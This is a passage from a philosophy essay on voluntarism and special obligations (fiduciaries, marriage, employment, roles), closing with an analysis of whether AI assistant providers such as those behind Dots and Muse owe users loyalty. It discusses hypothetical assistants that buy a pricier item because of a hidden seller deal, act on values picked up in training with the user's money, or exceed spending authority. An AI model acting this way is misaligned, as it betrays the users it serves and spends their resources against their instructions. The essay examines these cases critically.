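Klass raises a different problem, which is that Farah and Greg never made the agreement in step 3. Asking what well-informed people would have agreed to can help find terms that would benefit them both, but then the benefit justifies the terms, and the imagined agreement adds no further justification. Hardimon's appeal to roles that people would accept on reflection had the same weakness. So Easterbrook and Fischel might be right about what Greg's duties are without having shown that those duties come from his consent.

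The main alternative is that the relationship creates the duties. In *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, Galoob and Leib (2018) describe a fiduciary as someone whose power over another person's interests leaves that person vulnerable, and say this relationship triggers the duty of loyalty. Farah has told Greg things that could lose her the case, and she can't check most of his work. Her vulnerability explains why he can't contract out of honesty. It also fits DeMott's remark that disloyalty is a betrayal, not just a disappointment like an ordinary breach of contract.

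But if vulnerability creates the duties, it is puzzling that people can waive so many of them. Klass's partial answer is that the law can impose a duty and still let people waive it. A ski resort, for example, can ask its customers to give up their right to sue for negligence, and nobody concludes that the resort's duty to take care was only ever a contract term.

But this doesn't explain *Armitage*. Paula was young and couldn't manage the land herself, so on this view she should have had especially strong protection, but she lost the right to sue for anything short of dishonesty. The contract theory explains the result somewhat better, because Millett reasoned that if a contract can exclude liability for negligence, a settlement can too. Still, it is hard to call the clause Paula's own bargain when other people approved it for her.

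The relationship seems to explain better than agreement why fiduciaries owe loyalty at all, while agreement explains much of how far that loyalty extends. Easterbrook and Fischel's claim that these duties have no moral footing is the hardest part of their view to accept. If Greg sold Farah's secrets to her landlord in a country where no court would act, he would still have wronged her. They could answer that he had broken an implied promise, but then his duty would have the same moral footing as any other promise.

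## When does choosing to enter fail to bind?

Greg knew the rules of his profession when he joined it, and he could have turned Farah's case down. Many people enter relationships in worse conditions. They may not know the terms or may have nowhere else to go. The terms may be degrading, or leaving may be nearly impossible. Anyone who holds a hybrid view has to explain which of these defects cancel a person's duties and which only give that person grounds for complaint.

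### People who don't know the terms

Ines was wrong about one rule at one care home. Surveys suggest that people make similar mistakes about marriage and employment in general.

For *When Every Relationship Is Above Average*, Baker and Emery (1993) mailed a questionnaire to 300 people who had recently applied for a marriage licence in a Virginia city, and received 137 usable replies. None had been married before this marriage, and most were less than two months into it when they answered. The questionnaire contained 50 statements about Virginia's divorce law, some true and some the opposite of the truth. On average, people judged 60% of them correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. They did worst on how courts divide property, at 53%.

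Studying the law didn't help much. Baker and Emery gave the same questionnaire to law students at the start and end of a family law course, and the median score rose only from 32 to 35 out of 50.

The newlyweds were better informed about how often other people divorce. Their median estimate was that half of American couples would, which was about right, but their median estimate of their own chance was zero. Their expectations about custody couldn't all have been right, since more than 95% of the women and more than 40% of the men expected to get primary custody of any children if they divorced.

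One reply is that these people mostly liked the rules they didn't know, but approving of a rule isn't the same as agreeing to it. Baker and Emery also asked what the law ought to be, and a majority approved of the existing rule on 39 of the 50 questions. Some of the exceptions were important. For example, 65% thought courts should never award alimony to a spouse whose adultery caused the divorce, though Virginia courts could sometimes do so.

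A better reply is that the survey covered only divorce, not duties such as being faithful or looking after each other when ill. Most couples have heard about those duties at every wedding they have attended. So ignorance undermines consent to the financial terms of divorce much more than consent to the duties of marriage. The financial terms may need a different justification, such as protecting a spouse who gave up work to raise children.

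Kim (1997), in *Bargaining with Imperfect Information*, found larger mistakes about employment. In every American state except Montana, employment is "at will" by default, which means that an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason or for none. (Racial discrimination is one of the exceptions.) In 1996 Kim approached 398 people who were claiming unemployment benefits in and around St. Louis, and 337 agreed to judge whether eight dismissals were lawful. The instructions ruled out any contract and any illegal discrimination. Most people correctly accepted dismissals for poor performance and lack of work. These are the other six:

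| Reason for the dismissal | Called it unlawful | Missouri law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The employer personally disliked the employee | 89% | Lawful |
| The employer wrongly believed the employee had stolen money | 87% | Lawful |
| The employer wanted to hire someone cheaper | 82% | Lawful |
| The employee had reported a colleague's theft | 79% | Lawful |
| The employee had reported fire-safety violations to the government | 89% | Unlawful |
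| The employee had refused to take part in illegal billing | 87% | Unlawful |

People seem to have assumed that an employer always needs a good reason to dismiss someone. That assumption also explains their correct answers about the last two dismissals.

Even a clear warning had little effect. Kim asked people about a personnel manual that reserved the right to dismiss employees "at any time, for any reason, with or without cause". Among those who had already said it was illegal to replace an employee with someone who would work for less, 74% thought it was still illegal under this manual. *Norms, learning, and law* (Kim, 1999) reported very similar patterns in New York and California.

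An employer might answer that these workers should have known the rules, which would be enough to bind them on Millum's account of how people take on duties. But about four in five people got the rules wrong, and most of them still got one wrong after reading a plain statement of it, so it's hard to believe that they were all careless.

The workers, though, were mistaken about a protection rather than a duty. A cook who wrongly thinks the restaurant needs a good reason to fire her still has to turn up for Friday's shift. Her mistake matters more for any duties beyond her ordinary work. If the owner asks her to turn down a better job out of loyalty, and she would agree only because she thinks he owes her loyalty too, it is doubtful that she owes him this.

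Estlund (2002), in *How Wrong Are Employees About Their Rights*, suggests that employers may encourage the mistake. They usually act as if they have to justify a dismissal, so workers may be learning from what employers do and ignoring the manuals. Estlund points out that employers then benefit from workers' sense of security while remaining free to dismiss them. This is awkward for a hybrid view, because the law and the shared practice now differ on whether employers need a reason to dismiss someone. If the practice fixes moral duties, the workers may have been right about what their employers owed them, even though they were wrong about the law. An owner who has always given reasons for dismissals, and has let his staff rely on this, arguably wrongs the cook if he fires her on a whim.

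### People with nowhere else to go

Under coverture, which once governed marriage in England and America, a wife's legal identity merged into her husband's. *The Coverture Marriage and the Employment Contracts* (Ellerman, 2017) quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that during marriage "the very being or legal existence of the woman is suspended". A wife usually couldn't make a contract or keep her own wages. Yet she had to consent to the marriage, so coverture fits a hybrid view very well.

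Her consent is weak evidence that she accepted these terms, because her alternatives were so poor. Most professions excluded women, and a single woman without money often had to live on very low wages or depend on relatives.

Anderson (2015), in *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government*, the lectures behind her book *Private Government*, argues that many employees now work under a similar kind of unaccountable power. In Jacobin's *Where Despots Rule* (2017), she compares their contracts with the old marriage contract. The comparison is roughly this:

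1. The state wrote the default terms of marriage, and these gave husbands power over their wives.
2. Couples could change the terms in a prenuptial agreement, but they rarely did, because husbands hardly ever had an interest in giving up power.
3. The state also writes the default terms of employment, which let employers dismiss people at will.
4. Employers have just as little interest in giving up this power.
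5. So the fact that nearly everyone accepts the default terms doesn't show that the terms suit both sides.

People also leave default terms alone for reasons other than power. Only 1.5% of the newlyweds in Baker and Emery's study were interested in a prenuptial agreement about money, probably because they didn't expect to divorce. This still supports Anderson's conclusion, because people who never think about a term haven't shown that it suits them.

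Commenting on the lectures, the economist Tyler Cowen (2015), in *Tanner lecture comment*, says that he sees the economics differently and would begin with the practical trade-offs. An unhappy worker can give notice, whereas David Maynard needed an act of the legislature to end his marriage. But according to Cetty, in *Talking About Private Government*, Anderson thinks that leaving is a realistic option for only a small minority of workers. Even a worker who easily finds another job may not escape a term she dislikes, because other employers may all offer the same one. Kim notes that very few individual contracts promise dismissal only for good cause, so a cook who changes restaurants will usually move from one at-will job to another.

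Still, a lack of alternatives doesn't always cancel a duty. If only one surgeon in the region can perform an operation, a patient who agrees to a reasonable fee has to pay it. The lack of alternatives matters more when it explains why the terms are bad, as it would if the surgeon demanded the patient's house. Coverture was more like the second case, and the law that set its terms had also helped to limit women's other options.

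It also matters who would lose if the duty disappeared. If Tom took the night shift at the care home because there was no other work in town, he may have a complaint against his employer, but the residents still need him to stay awake.

Better alternatives wouldn't have been enough to justify coverture, however. Suppose a rich widow in 1800 knew the law, had no need to marry, and married anyway. It is still hard to believe she owed her husband obedience. The main problem with a contract like this is what it requires. Ellerman observes that liberal societies now outlaw some contracts, including coverture and selling oneself into slavery, even when people would make them voluntarily.

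### Duties that are too degrading to bind

Dworkin tried to say which groups can give their members genuine obligations without their consent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeske reports his answer, which is that only a "true community" can. Its members must believe that:

- their responsibilities to each other are special, and not ones they owe equally to outsiders
- each member owes these responsibilities to every other member personally, and not just to the group as a whole
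- the responsibilities come from a more general concern for each other's well-being
- the group's practices show equal concern for all its members

Jeske objects that a white supremacist organisation could meet all four conditions. Its members might care about each other a great deal. One possible reply is that they do have obligations to each other, but their duties to everyone else always outweigh those obligations. Jeske then asks why a joint commitment to mistreating people should create any obligation at all.

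Suppose two members of an organisation have been friends since school, and one doesn't visit when the other is in hospital. He may have let the sick man down as a friend. But if the sick man asks him to take his place at a rally, he seems to wrong nobody by refusing, even though he joined the organisation freely.

Dworkin's conditions cover only how members regard and treat each other. Adding a condition about outsiders would exclude the white supremacists, but it wouldn't explain why the resident who never joined the harmless West Side Reading Group can stay at home. If he had joined, he would owe the others something. Together, the two examples support a hybrid view that requires both voluntary entry and acceptable content.

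Moreau proposes a limit that resembles Dworkin's fourth condition but also protects outsiders. On her view, a role's obligations are genuine only if giving them to someone is consistent with recognising that her life and everyone else's are equally valuable. She thinks we must judge all of a role's duties together, because many small ones can add up to a very heavy constraint.

It is hard to exclude degrading duties without also excluding every duty that demands a large sacrifice. Moreau gives the example of water-keepers, a role that women in many Indigenous communities have from birth. Water-keepers are obliged to keep the community's water pure and to bear and nurture the community's children. Moreau thinks that requiring women to bear children for the sake of the community often fails to respect the value of their lives, and that in those cases they have no such obligation. But members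 of some religious orders give their whole lives to other people, and many parents give up a large part of theirs. Sacrifice is often part of the purpose of these roles. Excluding only duties that put someone's life at risk would be too weak, because it would still allow duties that very severely limit a person's freedom. Moreau admits that she doesn't know where to draw the line.

Comparing a nun with a wife under coverture may help a little. Both promised obedience and gave up control of their property. But the abbess had taken the same vows as the nun, while the husband gave up nothing comparable and controlled much of what his wife had lost. This suggests that we should ask how much a role takes from someone and also whether it puts her under another person's power for that person's benefit. Parents also sacrifice a great deal for a particular child, but the child doesn't legally control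 their wages.

A bad practice can also bind one party without binding the other. Moreau argues that where custom keeps wives from working outside the home, husbands have a duty to provide for them, because the practice has made the wives dependent. A husband under coverture could therefore owe his wife support even if she didn't owe him obedience.

Other duties may be unfair and still bind. Moreau thinks a daughter can have an obligation to care for her parents and also a fair complaint that the same custom requires much less of her brothers.

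### What people owe when they leave

Selling oneself into slavery is objectionable partly because the seller can never leave. But duties can also bind people who can't leave whenever they like. If Marcus could avoid owing Wen anything by ending their friendship on the day she asked him to visit her in hospital, he would hardly have had a duty in the first place. Leaving a relationship prevents new duties from arising, but it doesn't usually cancel those already due.

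Some people owe more than this. When the army officer stops fighting, she still owes her soldiers what Moreau calls a "moral remainder". Ideally, she would lead them somewhere they could decide for themselves whether to go on fighting. She may also have to check on them in later years and help them or their families.

On Moreau's account, the officer has this duty whether or not the war is just. She alone knows the full plan and the terrain, and the army expects her soldiers to obey her completely. Her duty comes from her power and their dependence on it, so even an unjust army can create it. She can't hand it to somebody better placed, because the US Army treats it as a duty commanders can't delegate.

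Most people who quit owe much less, because nobody depends on them as heavily or because someone else can take over. A cook can give two weeks' notice and leave. If Greg wants to drop Farah's case the night before her hearing, he should ask for a delay and help another lawyer prepare, but after that he can leave too.

If dependence is what matters, whether the officer chose to enter may not matter much. A conscripted officer's soldiers would depend on her just as heavily, so she would probably owe them much the same. A voluntarist could answer that she would only be fulfilling a general duty not to abandon people in danger. That duty explains why she must get them out alive, but less clearly why she should visit their families years later. A voluntarist might reasonably say that only an officer who volunteered has to do that.

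### What outsiders lose

People outside a relationship may have a complaint even if everyone inside it entered freely and accepts the terms. Scheffler calls this the distributive objection. He imagines three people, here called Ada, Ben and Carl, who have no special ties and have equal claims on each other's help. Then Ada and Ben join what Scheffler calls the In Group, whose members have to give each other priority. If a storm damages both Ben's house and Carl's, Ada now has to help Ben first. Carl has not joined, so Ada's and Ben's claims on his help are as strong as before.

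Ada and Ben enjoy belonging to the group and also have stronger claims on each other. Carl has neither advantage, and his claims on them are weaker than before. The result looks even worse if Ada and Ben were already richer than he was. Carl could start a group with other poor people, but then the poor would get priority only from each other, while the rich gave priority to other rich people.

Voluntary entry doesn't answer this objection, because Ada and Ben chose to join and Carl had no say. Scheffler considers a fuller defence:

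1. Close relationships are among the greatest goods people can have.
2. People can't have them without committing themselves to give each other priority.
3. So morality must permit such commitments.
4. People who make these commitments have a duty to keep them.

He thinks the objector can resist the last two steps. Carl also has an interest in what Ada and Ben commit to, so morality might permit their commitment only within limits. And even if Ada's interest in the relationship explains why she may favour Ben, it doesn't explain why she must favour him when Carl needs help more.

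The voluntarist objection concerns the burdens that special duties impose, so it is much weaker when people choose those duties. The distributive objection concerns the benefits that special duties provide, and choosing a benefit doesn't make it fair to those who go without.

Limiting what loyalty can require seems more promising. For example, Ada might have to repair Carl's roof before Ben's garden shed, even though Ben is in the group. Institutions can also help. If Greg represented the landlord and Farah couldn't afford a lawyer, his loyalty to his client would put her at a serious disadvantage. The best remedy would probably be to give her a lawyer too, rather than to make Greg less loyal. But no institution can supply friends to someone who has none, so part of the objection remains.

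### Changing a role from the inside

Someone who discovers that her role is flawed doesn't have to choose between obeying and leaving. Collins, in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, argues that the role itself can require her to challenge what other people demand of her. The argument concerns large organisations, including states, and distinguishes three sorts of demand:

- **Fundamental demands** follow from the organisation's basic purpose, which it couldn't lose without becoming a different organisation.
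- **Imposed demands** are what managers, colleagues and outsiders tell or expect her to do.
- **Derived demands** are what the fundamental demands require in her actual situation, even if nobody has noticed.

Suppose a bank tells a new financial adviser that she will pass her probation only if she puts customers into high-risk investments that don't suit them. Collins holds that the bank's basic purpose is to provide satisfactory financial services, so the adviser's fundamental duty is to give sound advice. Her role therefore requires her to challenge instructions that conflict with this duty. She could raise the matter with her manager or, in an extreme case, go to the press. Similarly, a citizen whose taxes pay for a clearly unjust war should protest it as part of being a citizen, although Collins leaves open whether the citizen should stop paying those taxes.

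Collins doesn't expect employees to question every instruction. In a large organisation nobody can see what everyone else is doing, so employees can often reasonably trust that their jobs fit together and that their combined work does no harm. They lose this excuse when they learn otherwise, as some may have at Australia's largest banks, which turned out in 2018 to have charged fees to dead customers and forged signatures.

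The bank's managers might say that its purpose is simply to make money. Collins answers that even Milton Friedman, the economist who defended the pursuit of profit, didn't think it justified lying or theft. Profit is a legitimate purpose only within such limits, so the limits are part of the adviser's role. Some organisations, perhaps including some criminal ones, can't respond to moral reasons at all, and Collins thinks their members have no genuine role obligations.

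This answer works better for forged signatures than for investments that are legal but unsuitable. To challenge unsuitable investments as part of her role, the adviser has to rely on the claim that the bank exists to serve its customers, and Collins concedes that an organisation's purpose can be highly contestable.

Whether the adviser's duty comes from her role or from ordinary morality affects who has the duty. A stranger in the queue who overhears the sales pitch has some reason to object, but the adviser has a much stronger one because she took on the job of advising these people. The source of the duty also affects what a hybrid view has to claim. If a role's purpose can count against some of its rules, a person who chooses the role doesn't automatically owe whatever others currently expect of her.

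Resigning might not be enough to fulfil the adviser's duty either. If she leaves quietly, the bank will pass her customers to someone else who needs to get through probation. Like the officer, she probably owes her customers at least a warning before she goes.

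## Who enters and who is bound when a user adopts an AI assistant?

An AI assistant is a program that people instruct in ordinary language. The first popular ones mainly answered questions and drafted text. Several that came out in 2026 also run errands, and users usually connect these to other accounts, such as email, a calendar and a payment card.

OpenAI launched its AI assistants, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects. They can also start work unasked. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that the user's new television is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dots can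 also sign in to websites with a password manager, and users approve any purchase made through OpenAI's Wallet feature (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

Meta launched a rival assistant, Muse, the same month. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) describes people using it to return products, cancel forgotten subscriptions and, in one case, negotiate a lower internet bill. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

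### What each party chooses

Suppose Oskar connects his email and bank card to an assistant and asks it to buy him a record player for less than $500. The provider is the company that offers the assistant and controls how it behaves. Sometimes there is also an operator, a business that builds a product on a provider's model, such as a travel company that sells a booking assistant.

| Party | What it chooses or controls | What it might owe |
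| --- | --- | --- |
| User | Whether to adopt the assistant, which accounts to connect, what to ask for | The subscription fee, and payment for purchases he authorised |
| Assistant | The steps it takes to finish a task | The provider answers for it |
| Provider | How it trains the assistant, what the assistant remembers, when to change it | Loyalty to the user, if the arguments below succeed |
| Operator | What its product is for and what instructions the model gets | Loyalty, as far as it controls what the assistant does |

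Philosophers can disagree about whether software could have obligations of its own, but a company certainly can, so the question is whether the provider is bound.

Marriage gives duties to both people who choose it. Oskar also chose a relationship when he adopted his AI assistant, but it mainly serves him, and he has few duties beyond paying. The voluntarist objection is a complaint on behalf of whoever bears the duties, so Oskar's choice doesn't answer a provider who protests that it never agreed to be loyal to him. We have to look at what the provider chose, just as we would look at what a lawyer chose in taking on a client.

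The provider freely chose to sell assistants, and it decided what they would do and whom to accept as users. The ideal of freedom behind the voluntarist objection also has less force for a company than for a person, because a company has no private life for unwanted duties to interfere with. Its employees and shareholders do, but they can usually leave or sell their shares. Still, selling someone a product is not the same as agreeing to put their interests first, so we need an argument that the sale commits the provider to doing so.

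### How a provider might become a fiduciary

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that companies behind AI assistants can be fiduciaries, as lawyers and trustees are. Lange calls these companies "developers". His argument is roughly this:

1. A provider has continuing discretion over things that matter a great deal to its users, such as their time, attention, mental health and ability to make decisions.
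2. Users can't adequately protect themselves, because they can't inspect how the provider trains, tests and changes the assistant.
3. As users go on using the assistant, they tell it more about themselves and come to rely on the provider's judgement.
4. By designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user, the provider undertakes to act in the user's interests, and users reasonably rely on this.
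5. Someone who has this sort of power over another person, and has undertaken to use it for that person, is a fiduciary.
6. So the provider owes its users the duties of a fiduciary.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Lange points out that discretion over someone's interests isn't enough to make one a fiduciary, since employers have it over their employees without being their fiduciaries. There must also be an undertaking, which can be implied. An assistant built for advice or companionship expresses attention and concern, and so invites people to depend on it.

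An AI assistant's design can amount to a commitment, even though a picture of a healthy heart on a cereal box doesn't commit the manufacturer to putting customers' interests above its own. OpenAI tells people that Dots will "get things done your way", and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Unlike the cereal manufacturer, these companies are addressing people who are deciding whether to let an assistant read their email and spend their money. An ordinary person who hired a human assistant after a pitch like this would expect loyalty, and the assistant would know that.

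The appeal to reliance is more troublesome. ABC News quotes Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant who wouldn't trust Meta with this much access to anyone's personal information. If most users came to agree with him, they might no longer reasonably rely on Meta to act in their interests. On a strict reading of step 4, Meta would then owe them less. But a company shouldn't be able to escape a duty of loyalty by earning a bad reputation, and a client who distrusts all lawyers is still entitled to a loyal one. So it seems better to say that the undertaking creates the duty, and that reliance mostly explains why breaking it does so much damage.

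Lange names three things that make an undertaking stronger: what the provider built the assistant for, how much it invites people to disclose, and how long it expects them to keep using it. He thinks that a general-purpose assistant can meet all three if someone uses it for months and gives it a lot of personal context. Once an assistant passes the threshold, its provider has four duties:

- **Loyalty.** The provider may not put its own interests, or an outsider's, ahead of the user's.
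- **Care.** It has to find out whether the assistant is harming people, including in ways that build up too slowly for a user to notice.
- **Good faith.** It may use its power over the assistant only for purposes that fit the relationship and that users could reasonably expect.
- **Candour.** It has to tell users what they need to know to protect themselves.

A companion demands more care and candour from its provider than a work tool does, but the list of duties stays the same.

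Good faith is the least familiar of these. Lange imagines a provider that makes its assistant argue with users more often because it believes this is good for them. The provider announces the change in advance and expects to lose money, so it is neither selfish nor secretive. Lange thinks it still wrongs users who set up the assistant to work differently. He compares it to a trustee who wrongs a beneficiary by choosing investments to suit the trustee's own ideology, even if the investments do well. He would allow changes that the law requires or that protect children and third parties.

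### Duties that come with a status and duties that develop

Lange distinguishes two ways of becoming a fiduciary. Trustees and agents acquire their duties when they take on a recognised legal status. Other people become fiduciaries because of how a relationship develops. For example, a neighbour might start by helping an elderly widow with her post and end up managing all her savings. Lange puts AI providers in the second group because they fit no existing category. They aren't ordinary sellers either, since users get continuing support rather than a finished product.

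The first group fits a hybrid view. A trustee chooses to accept the trust, and the law has already set her duties. The second group looks more like friendship, where Marcus took on duties to Wen through a series of lifts and confidences. Lange notes that users gradually tell assistants more about themselves, much as new friends do. But friends work out many of their duties between them, whereas Lange's four duties all apply as soon as an assistant passes the threshold. So this is still a hybrid view, because the provider chooses to make the undertaking and the fiduciary tradition fixes what follows from it.

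However, some of these duties don't seem to need time to develop. Suppose Oskar connects his card on Monday morning and asks for the record player that afternoon. The assistant finds the same model at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the provider has a deal with the seller. Riedl and Desai, who use these prices in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), point out that a human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Oskar got what he asked for within his budget, and he may never learn about the cheaper offer. He has used the assistant for only half a day, but his complaint is as strong as that of someone who has used it for two years.

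Lange could answer that the provider's undertaking was already strong on Monday, because it had built the assistant for long-term use and asked for Oskar's card at the start. This is reasonable, but it means the duty of loyalty begins almost immediately, as it does for people with a recognised status.

Riedl and Desai start from one such status, agency, in which a principal cannot spell out every instruction in advance. Computer scientists have the same problem when they specify a goal for an AI system. They have mostly responded by training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but the assistant that spent an extra $25 of Oskar's money could seem to be all three. Riedl and Desai therefore propose also training assistants to be loyal to the user, except where this would mean breaking the law.

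They don't claim that an assistant is already an agent in the legal sense. Agency requires both sides to agree, and software doesn't agree to anything. Courts can't fine or imprison it either. But the provider might still be Oskar's agent, carrying out his errands through software as a removal firm carries out its work with vans. The provider would probably reply that it only supplies a program, and that Oskar does his own shopping with it. That is hard to believe if the provider's training and instructions determine which shops the program searches and which offers it accepts. So I think Lange's second group suits companions that only talk, while there is a good case for putting assistants that buy and negotiate for people in the first.

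In another of Riedl and Desai's cases, the assistant chooses the more expensive seller because that seller is committed to ending animal cruelty, a value the assistant picked up in training. There is no secret deal and the provider gains nothing, but it has still spent Oskar's money on its own idea of what matters. Lange finds the same fault in the ideological trustee. The choice would be fine if Oskar had asked for a seller who was kind to animals.

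Riedl and Desai also worry about who gives the instructions. OpenAI's published rules from February 2025 required its models to follow the platform's instructions first, then those of the business using the model, and only then the user's. A ranking like this isn't disloyal in itself, because a provider needs some way to stop users from doing harm, but it becomes disloyal if a hidden instruction favours certain sellers while the user thinks the assistant is shopping for him. An assistant on a shop's own website may steer customers towards the shop's products, as a human sales assistant would, because customers can see whose assistant it is. In the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard similarly argues that policymakers should ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent is working for a corporation.

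### Does it matter that assistants seem human?

Erickson (2026) gives another reason for treating providers as fiduciaries in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*. People talk to AI assistants about their health and finances partly because designers made the assistants seem understanding, attentive and competent. Erickson argues that companies that design an assistant to behave like a human adviser take on an adviser's responsibilities. For example, if a user asks about small business loans and payday lenders have funded the platform, the assistant should disclose that funding. If a conflict of interest is serious enough, the assistant should decline to give advice and explain why.

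This is close to Lange's claim about undertakings, but it gives human-like design a larger part. That seems a mistake for assistants that run errands. A program with no name or voice that paid Oskar's bills through a plain form would owe him as much loyalty as one that asked about his day. A charming video game character can seem very human, yet no one thinks its designers must look after the player's finances. Human-like design is probably best understood as one way of inviting trust. It is good evidence of an undertaking when the assistant gives advice, but matters less when the user has handed over a bank card.

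These are mainly arguments about what providers ought to owe. Erickson says that fiduciary duties don't currently extend to conversational AI. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from August 2026, finds that nothing requires companies to disclose conflicts of interest in their agents. It recommends that the law classify both the company that trains the underlying model and the company that offers the agent to users as fiduciaries, especially in areas like finance and healthcare. According to Forkast, users couldn't waive this duty, which would make it a mandatory term.

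In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner published a draft AI AGENT Act. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) describes it as an attempt to create a federal registry of trusted agents and make agents operate like fiduciaries. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* (2026) compares the danger it addresses to hiring an estate agent who secretly works for the seller. If Congress passed a law like this, a covered provider would have a recognised status, and nobody would need to study its relationship with Oskar to know whether it owed him loyalty.

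### A tool owes nothing

Erickson argues that the duties to a user can fall on the companies that design and deploy an AI assistant. This answers the possible objection that an assistant, like a hammer, has no duties to its owner. He also replies that an assistant does much more than a hammer, since it guides people through many parts of their lives and adapts to their psychology. The reply about companies matters more because it holds even if the assistant is only a tool.

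It doesn't finish the argument, though, because hammer manufacturers are companies too, and they only have to make hammers that are safe and work properly. But a manufacturer has no say in what happens to a hammer after selling it, while Oskar's provider goes on deciding how the assistant handles his errands and can change it next week. A navigation app is clearly a tool, but if its owner quietly sent drivers on longer routes past restaurants that had paid for this, the drivers would have a complaint about more than a faulty product.

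The tool objection does succeed where nobody keeps this kind of control, as when people download a model and run it on their own computers. Lange leaves these cases aside. The company that made the model plausibly owes such users roughly what a hammer manufacturer owes its customers, as long as it didn't build in a hidden preference for some seller before releasing the model.

When several companies have some control, it is harder to say which one owes what. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that the law pairs each human agent with a principal, whereas an AI agent's behaviour depends on trainers, hosts, developers and tool providers as well as users. The duty of loyalty therefore doesn't seem to fall on any one party. Lange answers that duties follow control, so whoever sets the goals in training owes loyalty in setting them, whoever monitors the assistant owes care, and companies that share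 control share the duties. This is the right principle, but it won't help Oskar much if a provider and a travel company blame each other for an overpriced flight, because only they can check whose instructions caused it.

### Can a company be loyal to users and shareholders?

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that companies holding large amounts of personal data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties to the people the data is about. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that this would give company directors conflicting loyalties. Directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. If the business is built on advertising, those shareholders profit when it holds users' attention and exploits their data. Lange reports that Khan and Pozen also worried that courts might not be able to enforce such duties for so many users, and that the reassuring word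 "fiduciary" might discourage governments from taking stronger measures, such as breaking up the largest companies.

The conflict between duties is less serious than it looks. Directors may pursue profit only within the law, so they can't pay workers less than the minimum wage even if shareholders would like them to. A duty to users could limit directors in the same way. Erickson also points out that law firms and medical practices operate under duties to clients and patients, though they could have complained that such duties were unworkable.

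This shows that a company could have both duties, but it may still be strongly tempted to breach one. Lange accepts that the temptation is a problem in itself. He compares this to a trustee investing trust money in a business she profits from. She breaches her duty even if the investment does well, because her judgement was compromised. By the same reasoning, Oskar would have a complaint even if the seller with the secret deal had been the cheapest.

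Lange's rule is that a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if possible. If she can't, she must keep it from affecting her judgement, or else stop the activity. To neutralise conflicts, he recommends separating the staff responsible for engagement figures from those who design the assistant's behaviour, holding independent reviews, and recording why the company made each decision. But he doubts that this is enough at present. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, whereas a provider may train its assistant on the same measures of engagement that earn it money. If engineers can't separate the assistant's behaviour from the provider's financial interest, Lange's rule requires the provider to stop. This is much more demanding than the comparison with law firms suggests, and Khan and Pozen might say that it proves their point.

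For shopping, the conflict depends mostly on how the provider chooses to charge. Mark Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps (Bell, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, 2026), and he wants to raise this money through transaction fees and subscriptions (Sunny K S, *Meta's Muse AI*). A fee on each purchase would give Meta an interest in users buying more, and if some sellers paid higher fees than others, Meta would also have an interest in where users bought. Meta could remove the second conflict by charging every seller the same, and both by relying on subscriptions alone. It has already promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, 2026).

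Lange answers Khan and Pozen's other concerns mainly by claiming less than Balkin. He applies fiduciary duties only to assistants that people use over a long period, and he wants those duties to supplement regulation and competition policy. Enforcement remains difficult. Kolt (2026) warns that the usual ways of keeping agents honest, such as incentives, monitoring and penalties, may not work on AI agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. That is a good reason to require records that outsiders can inspect, but it doesn't make it acceptable for Oskar's provider to overcharge him undetected.

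A provider loyal to millions of users also faces a problem that a single lawyer rarely has. If Oskar and a stranger both ask their assistants to buy the same second-hand record player, the provider can't put each of them first. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. A modest solution would be to let both assistants bid without revealing to either person the most the other would pay.

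### What the user's choice still does

Oskar's choice settles several things, though it doesn't give the provider its duties. First, it identifies him as the principal, just as Farah's choice of Greg made her the client he owed loyalty to.

It also gives the assistant authority. Some of this is explicit, as when he sets a limit of $500, and some is implied. Riedl and Desai give the example of someone who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a courier, which lets the agent choose any reasonable one. But Oskar can't authorise the assistant to do something he has no right to permit. Amazon has refused to let Muse use its website, and a Muse user can't override that refusal.

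Finally, the user decides through his instructions what loyalty requires in practice. A loyal assistant looks for the cheapest record player if he wants to save money, and for the quickest delivery if he needs a present by Friday. He has less of this control when an assistant acts unasked. When a dot finds a better internet deal that the user never asked about, it has no instruction to follow, and he depends more on the provider's good judgement. Stanford HAI notes that someone has to decide how often an agent stops for approval, and that this could be the user or either company.

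The user's choice matters in a different way for the few duties that fall on the user. If Oskar authorised the purchase, he has to pay the seller, and his choice to authorise it is enough to satisfy the voluntarist. It is less clear who should pay when an assistant exceeds its authority. A human agent who spends $150 after being told to spend no more than $100 may have to cover the extra $50. Software has no money, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts think American law may not cover rogue agents. A bank can sometimes reverse the payment. Where it can't, it seems the provider should pay, at least if Oskar's instructions were clear, because the provider had far more control over the mistake than he did.

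Some people who use an assistant haven't chosen it. OpenAI switches Dots on by default for companies with its Enterprise plan, so an employee may have one without asking for it. Lange limits his argument to voluntary use. But if the provider's duties come from its own undertaking, it can still owe her some, much as Paula Armitage's trustees owed her honesty although other people had set up the trust. The principal, however, may well be her employer rather than her. The assistant might then not be disloyal in telling her manager how she spent the afternoon, though she would have a strong complaint if nobody had warned her.

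## What do the terms of service settle?

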